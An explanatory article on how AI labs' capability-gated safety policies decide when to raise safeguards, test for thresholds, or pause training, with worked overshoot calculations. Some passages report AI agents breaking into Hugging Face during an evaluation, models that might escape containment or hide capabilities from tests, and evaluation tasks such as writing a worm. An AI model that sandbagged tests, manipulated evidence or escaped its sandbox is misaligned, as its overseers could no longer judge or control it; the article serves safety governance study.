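# Crossing a danger threshold: when an AI lab should raise its safeguards, proceed or pause

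## Safety levels and the point where a model moves from one to the next

A capability-gated policy is a published rule by which an AI developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do. The developer names certain dangerous abilities in advance, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and promises stronger protections for any model that has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one of the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces parts of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to such policies.

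A capability threshold is the ability that triggers the stronger protections. Each new model is usually more capable than the last, so if developers continue, some model will be the first to reach any given threshold. That point is the crossing, whether or not anyone notices it. Developers cannot determine a model's abilities from its design, so they have to train it at least partly and then test it. A developer may therefore learn of a crossing when the model is already on its servers, under safeguards chosen for a weaker model.

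### The biosafety analogy

Laboratories that handle disease already work under graded safety rules. The US government's biosafety levels (BSL) run from 1 to 4, and a laboratory must meet a level's requirements before it works with the organisms assigned to that level. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly describes the levels: BSL-1 organisms do not threaten healthy adults, BSL-2 includes HIV, BSL-3 includes the SARS coronaviruses, and BSL-4 covers similar diseases that have no vaccine or treatment.

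Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this scheme in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously cannot cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by the model. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but posed no serious danger yet. One example is a model that can supply bioweapon information no search engine would turn up, but too unreliably for anyone to use. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought its competitors' best models probably belonged there too.

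A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can already do with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed an early ability to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined that early ability as a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of test tasks. An ability counted even if bringing it out took further work on the trained model, as long as that work cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training its first ASL-3 model.

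The analogy with biosafety levels fails at the upper ASLs. The people who drew up the biosafety levels could assign existing organisms to each one, as Vaniver pointed out, whereas the upper ASLs describe systems that nobody has built. Anthropic conceded the point and called its own approach "building the airplane while flying it". A second difference causes more trouble in practice. An AI developer finds out which level a model belongs to only after making it, whereas a virologist generally knows which virus is in a vial before opening it.

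Biosafety rules start all extraterrestrial samples at BSL-4 because their risks are unknown. Anthropic instead treated each new model as ASL-2 by default until tests indicated otherwise. Vaniver thought the 2023 text was unclear on this, and wrote that presuming ASL-2 is more convenient, because research can continue with roughly the existing security, while presuming ASL-3 is safer. Unlike some others who knew biosafety rules, a commenter who reported experience in BSL-3 laboratories thought the comparison was a good metaphor, but objected that the commitments were voluntary and might let policymakers look active without managing any risk.

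### What the model can do and what the lab has in place

"ASL-3" can describe either a model or a set of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged both uses in a footnote to its 2023 policy. It meant the label mainly for safety measures, just as BSL-3 is a specification for a laboratory, but it allowed that people would also speak of an "ASL-3 model" when a model's capabilities merit those measures. The distinction is central to deciding when to upgrade safeguards, because a model and its safeguards can be at different levels at the same time.

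Capability is what the model can do, and the standard is the set of safeguards the lab has in force. A safety level is a named tier in the lab's policy that pairs a range of capability with the standard it requires.

A lab that runs the ASL-3 standard while its model is still ASL-2 has adopted protections before it needs them. The policy exists to prevent the reverse, where a lab has an ASL-3 model but still runs the ASL-2 standard. Training a model past the threshold before the required safeguards are in force is called overshoot. A lab may overshoot knowingly, because it is in a hurry, or unknowingly, because its tests missed something.

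A model's safety level also depends partly on conditions outside the lab. Anthropic measured the added risk against a baseline, so a model could drop from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defences improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available by other means. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. Vaniver accepted the condition about defences, since biologists likewise move a pathogen from BSL-4 to BSL-3 once a treatment arrives. He was more worried about the condition on information, because a company whose model leaks a dangerous fact would have a reason to want that fact public. He would have preferred a fixed baseline, such as what search engines returned in 2021.

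### Why containment comes before the model

Anthropic divided the dangers into deployment risks and containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using the model, and Anthropic counted its own staff among the possible misusers. Safeguards against these risks include filters on requests, monitoring, and training the model to refuse. Containment risks come from merely possessing the model, because a thief could copy it or it could escape during internal use. Containment safeguards are meant to prevent such theft and escape.

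A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can try to remove its trained refusals, and the lab cannot recover the copy or control how it is used. Withholding the model from customers does not prevent copying, because the file exists as soon as training produces it. Containment safeguards must therefore be in place by then, while deployment safeguards can wait until launch because the lab chooses the date.

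In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to have ASL-3 containment measures in place before training an ASL-3 model and ASL-3 deployment measures in place before deploying one. It would pause training before a model's capability exceeded what the existing containment measures could handle. ASL-3 security was meant to make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and to ensure that even a state could not do so without significant expense. For deployment, the policy called for automated misuse detection, time limits for responding to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), and intensive attempts by experts to break each form of access before it opened.

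Anthropic recently followed the same order. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, so that it could first strengthen the protection of its weights and its work on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

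The risk that a model escapes its computing environment needs its own precautions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has since cut off the training of its frontier models from the live internet. During research, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a model can reach, because it cannot yet count on the model's own good behaviour.

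### How a lab learns of a crossing

Tests can prove that a model has an ability but cannot strictly prove that it lacks one, because a failed test may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, with better prompts, tools or extra training. Ruling out a crossing means showing with enough confidence, after enough elicitation, that the model has not reached the threshold.

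In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. But in its running log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) added that it was increasingly difficult to be confident of this, and that the assessment depended more on subjective judgment than the company would like. A lab in that position can apply the higher standard without establishing that the model has crossed the threshold, which is called precautionary activation.

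A lab can also set its tests to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The gap between the level that triggers the test and the dangerous level is called the safety buffer. If the buffer is wide enough, the test triggers while the model is still safe to hold under the old standard.

A lab may still not know whether its models have crossed a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to much of the company's private data, judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration factor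 of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, when the policy requires 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing, which Zinner quotes, that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. The possible crossing and the official one are about four months apart.

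### The three labs' policies at the end of 2026

Anthropic has heavily rewritten its policy since 2023. The current version appears to be 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. When Zinner checked the company's policy page in November, the newest dated entry was a risk report from August.

OpenAI's position is less settled. The current version of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. The old levels still applied two weeks later, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was its first to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release,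 but it does not seem to have published a finished replacement for the framework.

Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version dates from September 2025.

| Policy | Thresholds | What a crossing calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon; helping well-resourced teams make novel ones; AI systems in high-stakes settings that could carry out sabotage; automated research and development | A plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
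| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025, under revision) | Two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Critical Capability Levels for misuse (weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation), for AI research, and for misalignment | Security against theft of the weights, and deployment measures matched to the risk |

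OpenAI's two levels separate containment from deployment most clearly. A High model may exist in the lab before its release safeguards are ready, but a Critical model needs protection while it is still in development. OpenAI describes Critical cyber capability as the ability to find unknown security flaws, and ways to exploit them, across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

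Anthropic has moved furthest from the numbered safety levels of 2023. It still uses the name "ASL-3" for a set of protections that it says it will maintain or improve, but new thresholds no longer come with a matching numbered standard. For these thresholds, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and it admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards will be enough. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic no longer commits to the strictest measures regardless of what its competitors do. This makes the current policy more flexible, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company is late in raising its safeguards. The problem of what to do when a model crosses a threshold is clearer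 in the older design, which attached a fixed standard to each one.

### The question in its original form

Vaniver raised that problem in a comment on his post about the 2023 policy. A reader had argued that safety buffers already dealt with the uncertainty, because Anthropic treats a model as ASL-2 until its deliberately cautious tests trigger, and then brings in the ASL-3 measures. Vaniver replied that buffers help, but that models will always move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 at some point, and he would rather this happened in a lab already at ASL-3.

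He then imagined that researchers at Anthropic saw a 10% likelihood of "the next 4x scaling leading to evals declaring a model ASL-3". "Evals" are tests of capability. "4x scaling" probably means a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better methods. For example, a lab could achieve a fourfold rise by doubling both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its methods. Anthropic had promised to test again after a rise of that size.

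The 10% is the chance that the tests will classify a model as ASL-3, which differs from the chance that the model will be dangerous. A generous buffer can make the tests trigger on a model that is still safe, while poor elicitation can make them miss a dangerous one. The researchers have to decide before the training run, when they have no test results. The 2023 policy specified what to do once the tests triggered, but not how likely that had to be before they should upgrade in advance. Vaniver did not think the right choice was obvious, and asked, "Is 10% low enough to proceed, and what are the costs of being 'early'?"

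## Why the higher safeguards should be in place before the crossing

The costs of being early matter only if waiting for the tests has costs too. Vaniver's reasons for thinking that it does come to five steps:

1. If developers keep scaling up their models, some model will be the first to cross each threshold.
2. A lab cannot fully test a model until it has trained at least part of it.
3. Until the results arrive, the lab has to treat the model as belonging to one level or another.
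4. If the lab presumes the lower level and is wrong, it is holding a dangerous model under weak protection.
5. A lab that may be about to train such a model should therefore already meet the higher standard.

Hardly anyone would dispute that some model must be the first to cross the threshold if scaling continues. The claim about testing needs more support, because a lab can at least forecast what a model will do. In 2023, Anthropic promised to make such a forecast before every training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next level. But it described the forecasts as information for its executives and board, and did not commit to any action based on them.

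Testing during training is also difficult. Models come in discrete sizes, so a lab cannot easily stop at exactly the capability it wants, and a half-trained model may lack abilities that later stages of training will add. Anthropic also expected serious tests to take a long time, because testers would probably have to fine-tune the model first (train it further for the tasks being tested).

A lab also has no neutral way to store an untested model, because the weights are always under some level of protection. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training is harder to undo than release. A lab can end the risk from public or internal use by withdrawing access to the model, but stopping training doesn't end the risk of theft, because the lab still has the weights. METR compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society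 demands strong security long before deployment.

The conclusion also depends on whether meeting the higher standard early is worth the money and the delay, a question Vaniver left open.

### Presuming the lower or the higher level

Before test results arrive, a lab has to presume which level of safeguards a model needs. If it presumes the higher level for an ordinary model, it slows its research and pays for protection it does not need, but it can relax the safeguards once the tests come back. It cannot undo the damage if it presumes the lower level for a dangerous model and somebody steals the weights.

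This asymmetry favours presuming that a new model needs ASL-3 safeguards, though not for every model. If a lab's last model failed nearly all the warning tests and the new one is only slightly larger, the new model is very unlikely to cross the threshold, and ASL-3 security would add almost no protection. The case for presuming ASL-3 gets stronger as earlier models come closer to the threshold and as the jump to the next model gets bigger. How likely a crossing must be before the lab should act depends on the expected harm from acting too late and from acting unnecessarily.

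The presumption also needs an upper limit. If ignorance alone justified assuming the worst, a lab would have to treat every new model as ASL-4 or beyond. Vaniver mentioned in a footnote that the default for extraterrestrial samples is stricter than any existing BSL-4 laboratory could meet. Such a rule amounts to a ban until somebody builds a better laboratory. For AI models, a more workable rule would be to presume the highest level that the lab cannot rule out for the coming training run, given the previous model's test results. That would usually be the current level or the one above it.

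A finished model's refusal of dangerous requests does not justify presuming that lower safeguards are enough, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove the refusals easily. Anthropic therefore applied the ASL-3 standard to any model that was dangerous at any stage of its training, including before it learned to refuse.

### A timeline with invented numbers

Suppose a lab working at the ASL-2 standard trains a model that crosses the ASL-3 threshold on day 0. The numbers here are invented. A test on day 30 suggests that something has changed, and further tests confirm the crossing on day 60. The lab then starts upgrading its containment safeguards, which takes 120 days, so the ASL-3 standard is not in force until day 180.

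The lab's exposure is the number of days it holds the dangerous model under the lower standard, which here is 180. For the first 30 days, nobody at the lab suspects that the model is dangerous. For the next 30, they suspect it but do not know. For the last 120, they know the model is dangerous but still cannot protect it properly.

If the lab starts its upgrade *s* days after the crossing and the upgrade takes *u* days, the exposure is *s* + *u* days, or zero if that sum is negative. If the lab starts before the crossing, *s* is negative.

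| What the lab does | Upgrade starts | Higher standard in force | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for confirmation | Day 60 | Day 180 | 180 |
| Starts at the first worrying result | Day 30 | Day 150 | 150 |
| Learns of the crossing immediately | Day 0 | Day 120 | 120 |
| Starts 60 days before the crossing | Day −60 | Day 60 | 60 |
| Already meets the higher standard | Day −120 or earlier | Day 0 or earlier | 0 |

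Faster testing of the new model can save at most 60 of the 180 days, because the upgrade itself takes the other 120. To get below 120 days, the lab has to begin the upgrade before the model crosses the threshold.

Pausing on day 60 does not shorten the exposure either, since the weights are still there. Deleting them would cut it to 60 days, but the lab would lose the model. Under a procedure Anthropic set out in 2023, if a model had already passed the next level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene its chief executive, its head of information security and others to decide whether the danger merited deletion. If the company already had the next level's containment measures, it would only have to make sure they were active before it continued training.

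Some risk remains even with zero days of exposure. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to make theft expensive for a state, so a determined government might still succeed. The lab's own staff may also be using the model from day 0. METR warned that employees could misuse a powerful model, or that the model could pursue goals nobody intended. It said tests just before release come too late to prevent either, and asked labs to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

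The count also leaves out customers. If the lab releases the model on day 20, believing it to be an ordinary ASL-2 model, its deployment safeguards will be too weak as well. Anthropic's plan, if testers had underestimated a released model, was to stop offering it to new customers, check existing uses for serious dangers, and rapidly add the safeguards needed to keep serving current customers.

In 2026, OpenAI went through something like the invented timeline. On 7 August it determined that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's standards must stay ahead of the risks, but also that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI admitted that the new security requirements had brought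 great cost and delay to its research. It would have faced some of this whenever it upgraded its security, but because it did the work after the model existed, it also had to stop research that was already under way.

### How a pause can give the model away

Vaniver raised a danger that the day count does not capture. If a lab with weak defences against infiltration suddenly pauses to improve its security, it may leak the fact that it has an ASL-3 model. Thieves would then learn that the lab has a model worth stealing while the lab still cannot protect it.

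In the invented timeline, the lab pauses on day 60 and reaches the higher standard on day 180. During that time, an insider could notice that a training run has stopped, that a launch has slipped and that colleagues have lost access to the weights. If the news leaks on day 70, the lab still has 110 days without the higher safeguards, and each of them is probably more dangerous than the days before the leak, when no outsider knew what the lab had.

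Secrecy about a model's dangerous capabilities protects it to some extent, as METR acknowledged. METR still wanted labs to disclose these capabilities responsibly, though not necessarily immediately, because the public bears part of the risk. A lab that already meets the higher standard can more easily protect the model and inform the public. It does not have to stop work when tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, and it can announce the result without drawing attention to a poorly protected model.

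Vaniver gave no example of a theft that began with a pause, so this part of his case is a plausible conjecture. OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating and its own pauses together, before it had finished moving the work, and said it thought openness about the changes was important. Anthropic's decision to delay its next frontier model until January carries less of this risk because training has not begun and there are no new weights to steal.

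### The reply from safety buffers

The reader who defended safety buffers disagreed with most of Vaniver's criticisms. The invented timeline shows why buffers are attractive. If the lab stops training when the early test triggers and then upgrades its safeguards, the higher standard is in force by day 0. The exposure is therefore zero, even though the lab was at the ASL-2 standard when the test triggered.

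The same reader was optimistic that a lab could detect dangerous abilities in time. Vaniver had objected that such abilities might appear suddenly between tests. The reader replied that a lab looking for signs of a particular ability should notice them before the ability itself appears. When Vaniver asked how probable that "should" was, the reader answered that more sensitive tests could make it almost as probable as the lab liked, though never certain. The reader saw this as an engineering problem, not a flaw in the policy's core assumption, and was more worried about how a lab would show that a model with dangerous abilities was still safe.

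Vaniver answered that buffers help but do not remove the transition. With a buffer, the lab has to act earlier, while its model is weaker, but it still has to act.

That is true, but a lab can use a buffer to get the higher standard in place on time. If the buffer works and the lab does stop, the model crosses the dangerous threshold only after the upgrade, which is the outcome Vaniver wanted.

A lot has to go right for a pause to work. The lab must stop, perhaps for months, just when its newest model looks most valuable. Anthropic's 2023 procedure also let the company investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If it concluded that the model was not close to the next level's risks, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. That is reasonable if the test was too cautious, but the people deciding would have a strong commercial reason to conclude that it was.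 A single training run might also cross the whole buffer, which Anthropic tried to prevent by making the buffer wider than the interval between tests. Better prompts and tools might later draw more capability from a model that the lab had already judged safe. A lab that already meets the ASL-3 standard is much less exposed to all of these failures.

More sensitive tests also produce more false alarms because they trigger on weaker models, and each false alarm obliges the lab to pause, investigate or upgrade. A test that triggered on every new model would require ASL-3 safeguards for all of them, which is the same as presuming the higher level from the start. The two positions in the thread are therefore similar. Under both, the lab would upgrade before it is certain that a model is dangerous, but they differ over how much evidence it should wait for.

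### What the argument does not prove

A lab that expects to train a model near a threshold has good reason to upgrade its safeguards early, but that does not mean it should train the model. The five steps start by assuming that scaling continues, which Vaniver himself did not take for granted. He was "moderately optimistic" about plans to simply stop, and was not convinced that scaling until the tests trigger was dramatically better than stopping at once.

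As he understood it, the hope was to pause at a good moment and use the time to work on alignment and other preparations for advanced AI. He was not sure that a model just below ASL-3 would be much more useful for that work than the ASL-2 models of 2023. To use the biosafety comparison again, a BSL-4 laboratory is the right place to keep a BSL-4 virus, but having the laboratory is no reason to create a new virus.

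Upgrading early may even bring the crossing forward. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, a lab had to pause training when a model triggered its danger tests, unless it already had the higher safeguards in place. Anthropic wanted this result, since its stated goal was to make powerful models safe to use, not to prohibit them. But someone who values a pause as time for alignment research would count the months saved as a loss.

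Vaniver's argument also doesn't show that a careful lab should hurry to be first. He compared two labs making the same transition, one with strong safeguards and one without, and preferred the first. He did not compare a careful lab crossing this year with a careless lab crossing next year. That comparison depends on how rivals would respond and on whether the careful lab's safeguards work. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives some reason to doubt that they do.

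### When no lab can meet the next standard

Vaniver worried more about the move from ASL-3 to ASL-4. He thought the policy might handle the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well, leading everyone to believe mistakenly that the system worked, and then fail at the next step. The reader who had defended buffers conceded that this was possible and did not know of a better plan.

In 2023, Anthropic could list the ASL-3 measures and was preparing them. It could only guess that ASL-4 would require making the model prohibitively costly for a state to steal, even with help from a significant number of the lab's employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected this to require new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

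If the upgrade takes three years (another invented figure), the lab has to start that long before the crossing to avoid any exposure, and few labs could confidently predict which abilities their models will have by then. Detecting those abilities may also get harder, leaving the lab with weaker evidence for deciding when to start. Anthropic warned that a misaligned ASL-4 model could be aware enough to conceal its capabilities in some tests.

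A single company may be unable to provide some protections on its own. When Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* in February 2026, it cited a report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that robust protection of model weights against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. Nine months earlier, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a company lacks adequate measures, it can keep that commitment only by not training or deploying such models.

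OpenAI's Critical level raises a similar difficulty. Under its framework, a Critical finding in cybersecurity halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, calls this circular because OpenAI has never published the standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what would allow development to resume.

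The post also describes an informal search, done with Claude's help, through company frameworks and the research literature. It found many definitions of the capability that should force a lab to act, but no numbers for the conditions a lab must meet before it resumes. The one real exception was RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights, which covers only security. The closest proposal came from the researchers Alaga and Schuett, who would set a higher bar for resuming than for stopping but did not define adequate safeguards for each capability. The search may have missed something.

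If a lab has no standard it can meet, it cannot follow Vaniver's advice by upgrading early. It can either hold off training or train the model and accept the exposure. METR advised labs to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle, which points to holding off. According to GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a lab that keeps them alone might fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety.

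## Testing early enough to stop in time

A safety buffer works only if the lab tests often enough and early enough to stop training before the model becomes dangerous. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It aimed to make the tests trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

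The two schedules cover different kinds of progress. The fourfold rule mainly tracks pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, because that is where most of the computation goes. After pretraining, a lab can still make the model more capable with fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. The three-month rule was meant to catch those gains.

Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computation, so a lab cannot measure it directly. Anthropic inferred it from performance, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

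The tests for self-replication show how a buffer works in practice. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each meant to take a human specialist two to eight hours. In one, the model had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys. In another, it had to write a worm that spread across a small network of almost undefended machines. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm.

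Anthropic set this low bar deliberately because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved a lot without much effort, and because the tasks are much easier than surviving on the internet while people try to shut the model down. Even with this bar, a model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time has only about a 65% chance of passing a task in ten tries.

### The overshoot calculation

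If the tests raise an alarm at level E, danger begins at 6E. In the worst case, the lab tests a model just before it reaches E and gets no alarm. The next test comes after another fourfold rise, when the model is just under 4E. That test raises the alarm, and the lab stops training while the model is still below the danger level by a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

The lab will usually have more room than that. The next test comes somewhere between E and 4E, depending on where the last quiet test fell. The geometric midpoint is 2E, which leaves a factor of 3.

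Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue during testing. Suppose a training run adds one E of effective compute every 20 days. It reaches 4E on day 80 and 6E on day 120, so the testers have 40 days. If they need 60 and training continues, the model will be at 7E when they finish.

More generally, let *i* be the interval between tests, *b* the real size of the buffer, and *g* any capability gain the lab has failed to measure. At the next test the model can be as high as *i* × *g* × E, so the lab avoids an overshoot only if *i* × *g* is less than *b*.

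| Interval (*i*) | Unmeasured gain (*g*) | Real buffer (*b*) | Highest possible level at the next test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 6 | 4E | Safe by a factor of 1.5 |
| 8 | None | 6 | 8E | Overshoot by a third |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 8E | Overshoot by a third |
| 4 | None | 3 | 4E | Overshoot by a third |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4E | Safe by a factor of 1.5 |

A lab that stretches its testing interval to an eightfold rise in effective compute at least knows it has done so. But a lab can follow its schedule exactly and still overshoot if somebody finds a better way to prompt the model that is worth a twofold rise in effective compute. Testing at every twofold rise would restore the margin but require twice as many rounds of tests. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher safety levels might need testing this often.

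### What can break the scheme

The calculation assumes the buffer is known, but nobody can observe it. The tests measure how many tasks a model completes, and no formula converts "three tasks out of five" into "sixfold below the danger". To check the conversion, a lab would have to train the dangerous model and see how far it was from the tested one.

Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

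The same review found that Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late. A much more important finding was that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, where it produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. Someone who stole the model could easily use both, so omitting them leaves unmeasured the kind of gain that can use up the buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began to track such omissions.

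Capability can also rise suddenly. A sixfold buffer gives its full warning only if the easier abilities in the tests appear well before the dangerous one. If a model goes from failing at nearly everything to succeeding at nearly everything within one doubling of compute, the tests will give very little warning. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that performance might not rise evenly during a training run, and it expected to adjust the difficulty of its tests for half-trained models.

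Gains after pretraining are difficult to express as compute. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic still measured them in calendar time because it had no better metric. Elsewhere in the document, it informally estimated that these gains had been equivalent to about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, they would multiply effective compute by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six.

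The difference matters because the 2023 scheme has a worst-case margin of 1.5, which covers a gain of 1.3 but not 1.7. If a lab kept the sixfold buffer but let six months pass between tests, a model could reach 4 × 1.7 × E, or about 6.9E, without any sudden jump. The threefold figure is only a rough average, and the margin is too small to absorb much error.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose. In the current version of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on misaligned systems, but cannot guarantee this because the technology may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic knows its models closely, but its warning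 does not measure how often they hide what they can do.

Testing more often helps with the other problems, but not much with this one, because a model that conceals an ability at 2E can conceal it again at 4E and 8E. Anthropic has already stopped relying on capability tests alone for its strongest models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a separate sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

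### What happens after a test triggers

The 2023 policy had a response for each situation that a triggered test might reveal:

| What the lab finds | What Anthropic promised to do |
|---|---|
| Containment safeguards for the next level are ready | Activate them, then continue training |
| The safeguards are not ready | Pause training and analyse how dangerous the model is |
| The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level's risks | Write new tests, update the policy, then resume training |
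| The model is close to the next level's risks | Stay paused until the next level is defined and its containment safeguards are in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the weights, decide whether to delete them, investigate the failure and revise the policy |
| A released model turns out to be more capable than its tests had indicated | Stop adding customers, check existing uses for serious dangers and add safeguards where necessary |

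Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause and to give its partners continued access to models that had already passed. It also expected that the buffer would usually keep it from having to withdraw a released model, because a model could be over the test's threshold but still under the dangerous one.

The weak point is how Anthropic would decide that a test had been too cautious. It promised a "thorough analysis" but did not define what that would involve, who would do it or how much evidence would be enough. Critics objected that this left the company to judge whether its own test had raised a false alarm, even though it had a commercial interest in the answer.

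This objection also has a technical side. Anthropic counted a test as too cautious if its buffer was larger than sixfold, but the company could not measure the buffer. It would therefore have to dismiss or uphold the alarm without knowing whether the buffer exceeded that limit.

The policy partly addressed this concern. If Anthropic judged an alarm to be false, it had to write new tests and publish a revised policy before it resumed training. Its board had to approve any revision after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The board and the Trust would also receive the test results promptly. A lab does need some way to correct a bad test, because a poorly chosen task could otherwise stop its work indefinitely.

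Critics doubted that the trust was much of a safeguard, since a large enough majority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. But even a fully independent trust would have relied on analysis by Anthropic's own staff. The 2023 policy mentioned external audits only in its early guesses about ASL-4.

The check was also looser in practice than in the written policy. In the 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the five placeholder tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. It believed the new tests were better, and nothing in the review suggests that it was trying to avoid a warning result. Still, a company that can replace tests without going through the formal process could also use that freedom to remove a test whose result would be inconvenient.

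### Longer intervals and no fixed buffer

Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024 and removed the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer a lab needed between its models and a threshold. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The arithmetic above shows the drawback of waiting longer between tests, though a rushed test that misses half of a model's ability would be no better.

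Anthropic now tested models in two stages. It first ran a quick assessment to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if it had either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. If neither applied, the model normally needed no further tests.

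A model that did qualify went through a comprehensive assessment with four parts. Anthropic had to:

- identify the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- try to elicit those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without safety training;
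- forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round.

Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month. It also estimated that the effective compute of the most advanced models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.3 in a month, just within the old margin of 1.5.

The policy still allowed something like a buffer, at the discretion of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If a model tested just below a threshold, the officer could limit the next stage of training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

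A bigger change was that Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, even if the model had not triggered a particular test. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed. This rule led to the precautionary activation of stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

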